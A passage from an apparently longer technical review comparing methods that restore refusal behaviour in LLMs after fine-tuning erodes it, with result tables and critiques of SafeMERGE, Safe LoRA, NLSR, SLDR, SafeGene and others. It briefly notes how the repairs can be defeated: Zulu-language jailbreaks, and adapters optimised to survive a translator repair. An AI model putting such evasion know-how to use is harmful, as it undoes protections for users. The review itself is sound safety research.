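The effect of the cross terms varies in practice. *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that they interfere and degrade performance, and *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately typically lowers average performance by over 10%. *Mostly Reading* argues that one such comparison, by Tang and colleagues, also gave the original updates too little weight. With equal weights, the cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on eight vision tasks. For adapters trained on single documents, however, blending products scored at most 0.008 above the square-root version and as much as 0.035 below it, although the products in that test had also been reduced to a lower rank.

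Djuhera and colleagues define their blend on the products of A and B but don't say whether their program computes it that way. This is uncertain because they built one of their baselines with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the library's "linear" option works on A and B separately, while its "svd" option works on the product and then finds new thin factors that approximate the result. If SafeMERGE used the linear option too, the published α does not mean what the formula implies, and another team that blends products with α = 0.8 would be testing a different repair.

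An exact blend is easy to store by stacking the two As on top of each other and placing the two Bs side by side, with the blending weights multiplied into the Bs. Two rank-8 updates then become one of rank 16. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this construction for one of its merged models and factor-wise averages for others, and refers to both as averaging.

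### Results on mathematics and medical questions

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They sampled the models' answers to the harmful prompts in DirectHarm and HEx-PHI and measured the share that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged as unsafe. A second guard model, ShieldGemma-9B, gave slightly lower rates and nearly the same ranking of methods.

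They compared SafeMERGE with four other repairs. SafeInstruct mixes up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers into the task data, so it requires control over the fine-tuning itself. RESTA trains a model to be harmful and subtracts that model's update from the fine-tuned one. RESTA-Instruct blends every weight with the aligned model, as Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, had proposed. Safe LoRA selects matrices by ρ, as SafeMERGE does, but multiplies their updates by C. The table shows the percentage of DirectHarm answers flagged as unsafe:

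| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | RESTA-Instruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
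| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest rate in six of the eight settings and tied for the lowest in a seventh. On HEx-PHI, RESTA did better than SafeMERGE for Llama-2 (4.3% against 5.7% after fine-tuning on GSM8K), but SafeMERGE had the lowest rate, or tied for it, for each of the other three models.

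SafeInstruct, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE cost little accuracy on the task, while RESTA cost a good deal. Djuhera and colleagues report that RESTA-Instruct did only slightly better than RESTA on average. The table gives the accuracy of the other four methods for two of the models, in per cent:

| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
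| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 80.3 |

RESTA's low rate for Llama-2 on PubMedQA is no great success, because the model lost nearly everything it had learned. Safe LoRA had higher accuracy than SafeMERGE on both Qwen-2 tasks, although the workshop version of the paper credits SafeMERGE with the highest.

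These results show that SafeMERGE can remove most of the damage with almost no loss in task performance. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because fine-tuning runs seem to vary a good deal. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into PubMedQA, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 26.0% of the DirectHarm prompts, compared with 12.5% after training on PubMedQA alone. With 2,500 examples the rate was 12.2%. Adding a few safe answers is unlikely to make a model more harmful, so two runs of nearly the same training can probably end more than ten points apart. Most of the gaps between SafeMERGE and its nearest rival are smaller than that. Repeating each fine-tune with several random seeds would show which gaps are real.

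The harmful prompts also make a fairly easy test because they ask for harmful help directly. Djuhera and colleagues did not try jailbreaks, which disguise the request or argue the model out of refusing. A repair that restores plain refusals could still leave the model easier to jailbreak than it was before fine-tuning. Since the repair adds training on refusals, over-refusal is the side effect one would most expect, but their tests of ability would not reveal much of it. Besides the two tasks, they used MMLU and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about form, and few questions in any of these sound dangerous.

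### How much comes from the safe model

In six of the eight settings, the repaired model gave fewer unsafe answers than the aligned model had before fine-tuning. Undoing drift should return a model to its original level of safety, so the extra safety probably comes from the donor.

The donors were indeed safer than the aligned models. Djuhera and colleagues report these unsafe rates for the safe versions of Llama-2 and Qwen-2:

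| Safety examples | Llama-2, DirectHarm | Llama-2, HEx-PHI | Qwen-2, DirectHarm | Qwen-2, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 6.9 |

After fine-tuning on GSM8K and repair, Qwen-2's rate on DirectHarm was 8.2%, close to the rates of the best donors and ten points below that of the aligned model. The repair added only 30% of the safe update, and only to 34 of the 56 matrices. Adding part of the update from refusal training therefore seems to work almost as well as adding all of it.

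The size of the blend supports the same conclusion. With α = 0.8, each selected matrix in Llama-2 keeps 80% of its task update. The method selected 28 of 64 matrices, so it removed about 9% of the whole task update if all the matrices count equally. That alone seems unlikely to have lowered the rate from 27.8% to 7.5%. Nikkumbh and colleagues, working with another model, had to shrink a whole update to a quarter of its size to get a comparable improvement.

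For both Qwen models, the two methods that use examples of safe answers, SafeInstruct and SafeMERGE, always ended below the aligned model's rate, while RESTA and Safe LoRA, which don't use them, always ended above it. RESTA-Instruct stayed within a point of that rate in three cases out of four. This rough comparison suggests that the differences here depend more on access to refusal data than on how the methods choose matrices.

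Djuhera and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models on three collections of questions about telecom standards and engineering, and gave Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE the same thresholds. Because the two methods compute the same ρ, they must have selected the same matrices, so any difference in results comes from how they repaired them. SafeMERGE had lower unsafe rates and higher accuracy than Safe LoRA in all 12 combinations of model and collection. On one collection, for example, fine-tuning had raised Qwen-2's unsafe rate on DirectHarm from 18.2% to 34.5%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 21.8% and SafeMERGE to 12.1%. Accuracy after SafeMERGE was never more than 0.7 points below that of the fine-tuned model.

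Blending in a safe update therefore works better than multiplying by C. But this comparison doesn't test whether choosing the matrices by ρ helps, since both methods chose the same ones. An experiment that takes little compute could measure what the donor contributes. If the developer keeps τ and α the same and uses the aligned model as the donor, ΔW_s is zero and the blend only shrinks the task update. Any difference between that result and SafeMERGE's would come from the safe update.

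SafeInstruct did well in the telecom tests with very little safety data. For the smallest dataset, Djuhera and colleagues mixed in ten safety examples, and Llama-3.1's rate on DirectHarm was 9.8%, compared with 17.5% without them and 11.3% for the aligned model. With SafeMERGE, it was 8.5%. A developer who still has the task data and can train again may gain little from repairing the weights.

### Choosing τ and α

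Raising τ selects more matrices. At τ = 1 the method merges practically all of them and becomes an ordinary blend of the task update with the safe update. As τ rose, the models became safer but less accurate on the task. Merging just eight matrices substantially lowered the unsafe rate in every model tested. This could be because ranking by ρ selects the most important matrices first. It could equally be because a small amount of the safe update has a large effect, in which case any eight matrices would do.

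Lowering α has a similar effect to raising τ, because either change brings in more of the safe model. The best results came with α between 0.6 and 0.9. In the experiments that varied τ, Djuhera and colleagues set α to 0.8 for the two Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2. They note that α and τ have to be tuned together. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of safety in models fine-tuned for telecoms, describes this as a drawback, because Safe LoRA has only one setting to tune.

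Djuhera and colleagues chose τ and α on the same prompts that they report in the main results, which tends to inflate any method's results. The safety benchmarks have no separate portion for tuning, and they point out that earlier work, including all their baselines, did the same. But the bias varies by method. SafeMERGE has τ, α and a choice among four safe models, so it has more chances to fit the quirks of those prompts than a method with a single setting.

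*SafeMERGE* reports one check, for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, that tuned the settings on 20% of the data and evaluated them on the other 80%. The search again chose a τ of about 0.7, and the scores were "statistically consistent" with the main ones, though the paper gives no figures for them. The paper concludes that the settings are structural and do not depend on the data. One model and one task are too little evidence for that, and the thresholds reported elsewhere vary. The best value for that model on the full data was 0.75, *SafeCOMM* found thresholds of around 0.6 to be best, and the workshop version's experiments varying α for Llama-2 used 0.5 where the later version has 0.7. The check does make it unlikely that tuning on the test prompts accounts for a fall from 28.3% to 8.8%. It does not show whether a developer can use the paper's τ = 0.7 on a new model without measuring anything.

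### TIES and DARE

Step 5 can use other merging methods, and Djuhera and colleagues tried two, DARE and TIES. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random part of each update's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps half the entries, an entry of 4 becomes either 0 or 8, and its average stays at 4. Hugging Face's *Model merging* describes TIES as trimming redundant entries, choosing a sign for each position where the updates disagree, and averaging only the values with that sign. If the task update has +0.5 at some position and the safe update has −0.3, an equal blend gives +0.1, while TIES keeps the +0.5 and discards the −0.3.

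DARE made almost no difference. Its unsafe rates and accuracies were within 0.7 points of the plain blend's in all eight settings. TIES behaved very differently:

| Model and task | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, plain blend | Accuracy, TIES | Unsafe, plain blend | Unsafe, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.67 | 26.96 | 26.46 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.20 | 72.20 | 55.20 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
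| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 73.80 | 78.50 | 74.20 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 74.40 | 79.00 | 74.60 | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.38 | 72.90 | 60.73 | 8.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.60 | 80.30 | 75.40 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 54.60 | 78.40 | 56.70 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 73.20 | 79.50 | 75.10 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

TIES worked well in the first setting. In the other seven, accuracy fell back to within 2.4 points of the aligned model's, and in six of those the unsafe rate was well above the plain blend's. The models had lost both the new skill and most of the benefit of the safe update. The lost accuracy is surprising because the matrices above the threshold should still have had their full task updates. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may even reinforce them, which would explain the unsafe answers but not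 the lost accuracy. They leave the question to later work.

Blending the factors A and B instead of their products might explain both. PEFT's "ties" option trims and compares the entries of A and B, not those of the update itself. The signs of those entries are partly arbitrary, since flipping the signs of a column of B and the matching row of A leaves the update unchanged. A sign vote can therefore discard parts of either update for no good reason. DARE is less exposed to this because, if it drops entries of A and B independently, their product still equals the original update on average. Running TIES once on the factors and once on the products, with everything else the same, would test this explanation.

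TIES also has a drawback in a related setting. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) merges a safety adapter with a user's adapter after removing the parts of the safety adapter that interfere with the user's. It compares this method with TIES, plain task arithmetic and LoRA-LEGO. Some of these gave slightly lower harmfulness scores than the paper's own method, but with a clearer drop in accuracy on the user's task. General merging methods treat the two updates alike, whereas in a repair one of them holds the skill that the developer wants to keep.

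## Other ways to choose and repair layers

SafeMERGE determines both which weights to repair and how to repair them, but a developer can make these choices separately. Other methods project the selected updates, delete them, shrink them, patch them from a safer model, or leave them unchanged and add a newly trained update. Some methods select weights based on what fine-tuning changed, while others use only the aligned model and so pick the same layers regardless of the fine-tuning data.

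### Projection and deletion

Safe LoRA selects each matrix whose projection score ρ is below τ and replaces its update:

ΔW → CΔW, with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

C also rescales what it keeps, because it is not a true projector. Along each output direction of V, it multiplies the update by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is V's strength in that direction. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so in a square matrix their average equals the root mean square of V's entries. Individual weights in a 7B model are typically a few hundredths or smaller, and alignment training probably moves them by less than that, which would put the average factor far below 1. Projecting an update with C would then nearly delete it, unless the update lies along V's few strongest directions.

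The published results fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights, and projected every update:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | No refusal phrase | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
| Repaired | 1.055 | 3.03% | 6.34 |
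| Fine-tuned on all weights | 4.71 | 95.45% | 4.33 |
| Repaired | 1.05 | 3.03% | 6.40 |

Both repaired models are practically indistinguishable from the aligned one, as they would be if the fine-tuning had been discarded. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also lost what it had gained from fine-tuning. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.18 to 5.85 during the harmful training and fell to 5.05 after the repair.

Layer selection is better tested when fine-tuning also teaches the model a useful skill that the repair could damage. After training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, 45.5% of Llama-2's answers to harmful prompts had no refusal phrase. Projecting seven of the 64 matrices lowered this to 8.8%, and ROUGE fell only from 50.7 to 49.8. Lowering Llama-3's rate from 20.6% to 10.3% required projecting about 35% of its matrices.

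SPLoRA ranks the updates by E-DIEM, the rescaled distance between an update and its projection, and sets the ten highest-ranked to zero instead of projecting them. Ao and colleagues adapted four attention matrices per layer (128 in Llama-2-7B) on a similar mixture of summaries and harmful examples. For Llama, deleting ten updates lowered the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 25.3% to 6.9%, close to the aligned model's 5.2%, with almost no loss of ROUGE. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 70.5% to 25.6%, still well above the original 9.3%. SRLoRA, the variant that keeps the projections, gave similar rates (6.7% and 29.7%), so the part of an update that projection preserves seems to matter little.

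In Llama-2, the rate fell from 7.9% after deleting five updates to 6.9% after ten, then rose to 7.6% after 15 and 8.6% after 20. Deleting all 128 would restore the aligned model and its 5.2% rate, so the rise after ten is either noise or a sign that the remaining updates work badly without the deleted ones. The harmfulness scores also contain an error, since SPLoRA's mean after training on Alpaca is 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1.

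Ao and colleagues report that pruning cut inference time by about 12.5%. That is a surprisingly large reduction from removing ten small updates out of 128, and shorter answers might explain part of it. Pruning would not speed up inference if a developer added the LoRA updates to the original weights before deployment, because the updates would then add no inference time.

In Llama-2, E-DIEM picked matrices from the whole network, whereas the cosine rule picked mainly from the first and last layers. Most studies place refusal in Llama models between a fifth and a half of the way through the network, so if the cosine rule works, it probably doesn't work by finding those layers.

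### Shrinking the parts outside the subspace

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also starts from V, but it treats every adapted matrix and shrinks some parts of each update more than others. It finds the main output and input directions of V, keeping enough of each to hold 95% of V's energy. Including the input directions addresses one weakness of ρ, which does not account for the inputs that trigger an update.

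The two sets of directions divide an update into four blocks. One lies inside both sets, two lie inside only one of them, and the last lies outside both. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies every other block b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref), with E_ref = E_inside + 0.05·E_total

where E is the energy (the squared norm) of a block. The formula comes from minimising the change to the update plus a penalty on the energy outside the aligned block.

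If the block inside both sets has 40% of the energy and the other three have 20% each, E_ref is 45% and each of those three keeps 69% of its size. If the block inside both sets has 5%, the two mixed blocks have 15% each and the outside block has 65%, E_ref is 10%. The mixed blocks then keep 40% of their size, the outside block keeps 13%, and the norm of the whole update drops to a third of its original value. No block can fall below about 5% of its original size.

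Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They then measured instruction following on IFEval and counted AdvBench answers without a refusal phrase:

| Model | Version | IFEval | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Aligned | 73.6 | 2.7% |
| | Fine-tuned | 83.0 | 60.6% |
| | CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7% |
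| Gemma-3-4B | Aligned | 76.5 | 2.5% |
| | Fine-tuned | 84.4 | 48.9% |
| | CSULoRA | 85.8 | 1.4% |

Llama kept 60% of its IFEval gain, and Gemma kept all of it. These are impressive results for a repair that needs no data, though they come from one training run per model and one set of blunt harmful requests. They also don't show whether the four blocks matter. A control that shrank each update evenly to the same final norm would show how much of the benefit comes from V and how much from the smaller update.

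### Patching neurons from a safer reference

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, replace small pieces of a layer and leave the rest of it as fine-tuned. The pieces come from a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. To build it, they first train a LoRA update W₀ on 2,000 questions with harmless answers, then continue with preference training (which rewards the safer of two answers) to obtain W_a. The reference extends the line from the first to the second:

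W_e = (1 + β)·W_a − β·W₀

With their β of 0.9, a weight that moved from 1.0 to 1.2 during preference training becomes 1.38.

Next they look for "safety-critical neurons", which in this method are single entries of the thin LoRA matrices. They approximate each matrix in a way that best preserves its outputs on safety data, and mark the largest 20% of the entries. For each layer, they compute the cosine between the marked regions of the reference and fine-tuned models, and rank the layers from least to most similar. A random draw then decides which layers to patch. The probability of leaving layer j alone is

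Pⱼ = P_L + δ·rⱼ/N

where rⱼ is its rank among N layers. Yi and colleagues set P_L to 0.5. If δ were 0.2, a model with 32 layers would patch its most damaged layer 49% of the time and its least damaged one 30% of the time. The ranking therefore has a weak influence, and two repairs of one model can patch different layers.

They prefer this to a threshold because thresholds did not carry over between alignment methods. With the same threshold, a model aligned with the preference method ORPO had fewer than a fifth as many damaged layers as a model aligned with KTO, another preference method.

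For Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, with 5% harmful examples, NLSR lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 20.4% without reducing accuracy. On GSM8K the share fell from 53.2% to 15.4%, and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. Patching randomly chosen entries in the SST-2 model lowered the share only to 46.1%, so the choice of weights mattered here. The choice of reference also mattered in a separate comparison on AGNEWS, a news classification task, where the share of harmful answers was 29.9% after patching from the extrapolated reference, compared with 44.4% without the extrapolation. As with SafeMERGE, much of the repair comes from a donor that is safer than the developer's original model.

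When Yi and colleagues patched one group of layers at a time, patching layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful answers the most. Zong and colleagues' best single-block transplant used the same layers. But patching them also lowered accuracy on AGNEWS considerably, which suggests that the new skill depended on these layers too.

### Adding a small trained update

SLDR and SafeGene leave the task update intact and add a second update that teaches refusal. Both select the layers before the developer fine-tunes the model, so the selection doesn't depend on what the fine-tuning damaged.

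SLDR uses the signed refusal score described earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the extremes are neighbours: layer 13 scores +200 and layer 12 scores −185. Zhang and colleagues train a recovery adapter on these two layers with 100 harmful prompts and safe answers. They then switch the adapter on only for requests that look harmful. The router takes the hidden state of the request's last token at the highest-scoring layer and computes

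s = (mean cosine with harmful reference prompts) − (mean cosine with harmless ones)

If s is above zero, the adapter stays on. The router reads this state from the repaired model, so a harmless request to Llama-3.1 must pass through layers 12 and 13 a second time without the adapter. This adds little computation, but it makes SLDR the only method here that changes how the model runs.

After repair, the scores on direct requests were close to perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on SST-2 with up to 20% harmful examples, the average share of flagged answers fell from 11.5% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 92.3%. For Mistral-7B, the share fell from 49.4% to 0.1%. On DirectHarm, whose prompts come from a different collection than the recovery data, it fell from 15.8% to 1.8%. The repair helped much less against jailbreaks. When the requests were in Zulu, the repaired Llama still gave unsafe answers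 to 61.5% of them, compared with 66.8% without repair.

The choice of layers mattered little in Mistral, where training the adapter on other layers worked about as well (0.2% flagged). In Qwen2.5-7B, the flagged rate started at only 3.2% and fell to 0.9% with other layers and 0.2% with the chosen pair. The router made a much larger difference to task accuracy, raising it on AGNEWS from 72.7% with the adapter always on to 84.3%. Repairing two layers therefore interferes with the task, and SLDR protects the task mostly by not applying the repair to it. A fair baseline would be a detector that answers every suspicious request with a stock refusal, which might do nearly as well.

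Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, aim for a repair that a developer can reuse each time a model is fine-tuned again. They damage an aligned model slightly, then train a LoRA update in every layer to bring back the original's behaviour. The updates from this step are the "safety vectors". To decide which to keep, they measure the average length of the hidden states after each layer:

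c = max(0, μ_harmful − γ·μ_harmless)

Keeping the 70% of layers with the highest c did somewhat better than keeping a random 70%. However, the measure may rank later layers higher for reasons unrelated to safety, because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth. With γ = 1, the same 2% difference gives a c of 2 when the lengths are around 100 but only 0.2 when they are around 10.

For each fine-tuned model, the developer then trains one mixing weight, αₗ, per kept layer to set the strength of that layer's safety vector. Wang and colleagues tested how much this training helps by fixing every αₗ at 1. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's share of harmful answers was only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points higher than with trained values, so most of the safety improvement came from the vectors themselves.

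Across five models and four classification and reasoning tasks, fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, and accuracy stayed at 90.1%. The 32% rate looks surprisingly high for aligned models before fine-tuning, probably because of the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge flagged about 43% of answers after fine-tuning and 32% after the repair. In a sample of 2,400 answers, a second judge flagged 80 after fine-tuning and 11 after the repair. Both judges found fewer harmful answers after the repair, but they differed widely on how unsafe the model was.

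### Learning how much to correct

All these rules come from a researcher's idea about which weights matter. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, train a network to make the correction instead. They call the method neural weight translation. They address a developer who downloads a finished LoRA adapter and has neither its training data nor any safety data. For eight subjects such as medicine and law, they trained pairs of adapters, one on the subject alone and one on the subject plus safety examples. Two translators learn from these pairs to turn an adapter of the first kind into one of the second. One translator makes cautious changes and the other makes drastic ones. A gate g blends their outputs for each thin matrix:

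W = (1 − g)·W_cautious + g·W_drastic

The gate computes g, again a learned mixing weight, from the layer's position and simple statistics of the matrix, such as its mean, variance and norm. The gate blends the two thin factors separately, so their product contains the cross terms that can disturb a merged update.

The starting models were pretrained releases with no refusal training, so the method supplies refusals that the adapter never had. The average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13% across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on subject questions fell by 3.7 points, compared with 23.0 points for the drastic translator alone. The repair was much weaker on 14 adapters published by other people, where harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. A publisher who has the translator can also defeat the repair by optimising an adapter to survive the translation.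 Such an adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions after repair, compared with 2.5% without that optimisation.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate had almost no correlation with depth (−0.09) but a strong one (0.85) with the relative size of the correction each matrix needed. It was highest for the MLP down matrices. The gate receives the layer's position, so it should have learned to use depth if depth were a good guide to where safety repairs belong. The 0.85 may overstate how closely the gate follows correction size, because it pools the two factors of every LoRA update. Standard LoRA training starts one factor at zero and the other at random values, so a gate that only differed between the two factors could also produce a high correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each factor would show whether this explains the result.

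Arazzi and colleagues also use their pairs to argue against any repair based on a fixed subspace. For each subject, they subtract the ordinary adapter's update from the safe one's. These differences have an average cosine of only 0.028 between subjects, but this is limited evidence that what makes a medical adapter safe is unrelated to what makes a legal one safe. An adapter and its own safe version had a cosine of just 0.207, so much of the difference between them could be ordinary variation between training runs, which would look unrelated across subjects anyway. Training the same adapter twice without safety data would show how large that variation is. A small shared component could also matter a great deal, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect.

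### The same methods in other hands

Several of these papers use Safe LoRA as a baseline, which makes it possible to see how far its results carry over. The table gives the percentage of answers that each team counted as harmful. Their prompts and scoring differ, so only the change within a row is meaningful:

| Tested by | Model | Before repair | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 45.5 | 8.8 |
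| Ao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Yi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 56.6 | 52.1 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 48.9 | 4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Pretrained model, eight subjects | 71.4 | 53.7 |

The two rows from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues are the most informative because the team, training data and threshold (0.5) were the same. Safe LoRA repaired Gemma almost completely and did nothing for Llama. We would expect this difference if ρ depends heavily on the shape of V, which varies between models. The threshold must be set separately for each model, and teams testing a rival's method have little reason to set it carefully.

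CSULoRA also performed worse outside its own paper. It removed 97% of the successful attacks on Llama-3.2-3B in that paper but 19% in the tests by Arazzi and colleagues, who supplied the aligned model it requires. One possible reason is that the shrinkage depends on the shares of energy in the four blocks and not on the update's size, so a very large update remains large after the repair.

The rankings of layers don't agree either. Zhang and colleagues compared their signed scores for Llama-3.1-8B with three other published measures. Of SLDR's top ten layers, four were also on the list based on a learned protective perturbation, four on the list based on gradients from harmful data, and two on the list based on attention patterns. Ten layers picked at random from the model's 32 would include about three of SLDR's top ten on average.

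### What each method needs

Safe LoRA, SPLoRA, CSULoRA and the selection step of SafeMERGE all use V. A developer needs only the base and aligned weights to apply them, but can't do so if the model's maker has kept the base version private. SLDR measures behaviour by counting refusals. SafeGene measures activations to choose layers and then learns their strengths, and NLSR compares weights with a reference produced by preference training. Only neural weight translation learns the whole rule. It requires nothing from the developer, because whoever publishes the translator has already trained 64 pairs of adapters for that base model.

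| Method | Selection signal | Unit | Repair | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | ρ below a threshold | Adapted matrix | Project the update with C | Base and aligned weights |
| SPLoRA | Highest E-DIEM | Adapted matrix | Delete the update | Base and aligned weights |
| CSULoRA | None | Blocks of every adapted matrix | Shrink what lies outside V's main directions | Base and aligned weights |
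| SafeMERGE | ρ below a threshold | Adapted matrix | Blend with a safe update | Base and aligned weights; a safe model trained on harmful prompts with safe answers |
| NLSR | Similarity of safety-critical entries to a reference, then a random draw | Entries of LoRA matrices | Patch from the reference | Two stages of safety training, with 2,000 examples each |
| SLDR | Highest and lowest signed refusal score | Transformer layer | Train an added update and switch it on for suspicious requests | About 100 harmful prompts with safe answers; training after each fine-tune; routing at inference |
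| SafeGene | Longer hidden states on harmful prompts | Transformer layer | Add a stored safety vector at a trained strength | 3,000 safety examples once; a few more and brief training after each fine-tune |
| Neural weight translation | Learned gate | Thin LoRA matrix | Blend two translated versions | A translator trained on paired adapters for the same base model |

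## Does choosing layers beat simpler repairs?

A layer-selective repair mixes safer weights into only some of a model's layers. If the model then gives fewer harmful answers, the choice of layers may still have contributed nothing, because the same amount of repair might have worked anywhere in the network. In that case, a developer could skip the scores and thresholds used to select layers and apply a single mixing weight to all of them.

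### Controls that would isolate the choice

With its Llama-2 settings, SafeMERGE replaces 20% of the task update with the safe update in 28 of the 64 adapted matrices and leaves the other 36 unchanged.

A random control would apply the same repair to 28 randomly chosen matrices, with the same numbers of query and value matrices as the selected set. One random set could do well by chance, so the developer would need perhaps 20. Selection helps if the selected set does better than nearly all the random ones.

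A whole-model control would spread the same amount of safe update over all 64 matrices. The average safe share is

(28 × 0.2 + 36 × 0) / 64 = 0.0875

so the matched blend uses α = 0.9125 everywhere. The same calculation gives a safe share of 0.091 for Llama-3.1 and 0.182 for Qwen-2, where 34 of 56 matrices receive a share of 0.3.

At the same average safe share, a selective change has a larger norm than a whole-model blend because it is concentrated in fewer matrices. If every matrix would change equally for a given share, the norm of the selective change is proportional to 0.2·√28, and the norm of a whole-model blend with safe share *s* is proportional to *s*·√64. The two are equal at *s* = 0.132. It would therefore be best to run the whole-model blend at several shares and plot unsafe answers against task accuracy. Choosing layers is worthwhile if it gives fewer unsafe answers than the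 whole-model blend at the same accuracy.

Projection and deletion do not use a donor, so the natural control for them is to shrink the update. If projection cuts the norm of one matrix's update from 2.0 to 0.5, the control multiplies the original update by 0.25, which gives the same norm but keeps the original direction. Shrinking each matrix's update by its own factor tests whether the projection's direction matters. To test the choice of matrices, the developer would instead shrink every matrix's update by the same factor, so that the total update has the same norm as after the repair.

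### Random layers

In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, SafeGene did somewhat better with the 70% of layers that Wang and colleagues selected than with a random 70%. Keeping 70% of the layers also did better than keeping all of them, but keeping fewer than 70% made the model less safe.

This test was unlikely to show a large effect. The model has 28 layers and each set contains about 20, so any two sets of 20 share at least 12 layers, and about 14 on average. The chosen and random repairs therefore restored mostly the same layers, and a small gap between them could be due to either a good selection rule or a random draw that happened to be poor.

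Random controls for other methods gave mixed results. Yi and colleagues found that patching random entries worked far worse than patching the ones NLSR selected, but NLSR chooses small pieces of matrices as well as layers. In the SLDR experiments on Mistral, training the adapter on other layers worked about as well as training it on the chosen pair. The SafeMERGE experiments have no random control.

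Wang and colleagues also compared SafeGene with SafeMERGE, using the same fine-tuned models and the same 3,000 safety examples for both. On two sets of harmful prompts, SafeMERGE lowered the average share of harmful answers from 47.5% to 37.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 54.8% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. SafeGene lowered it to 33.8% and 32.0%, respectively. Average task accuracy stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned models' in all four cases.

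Even with every strength fixed at 1, SafeGene left the larger model with fewer harmful answers on BeaverTails than SafeMERGE did (36.0% versus 40.7%). SafeGene applied a full-strength safety update to most of the network, while SafeMERGE applied a partial one to selected matrices. The amount of safety update may therefore matter more than restricting it to selected locations, though SafeMERGE ran with its default settings here and the two methods trained their safety updates differently.

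### Blending the whole model

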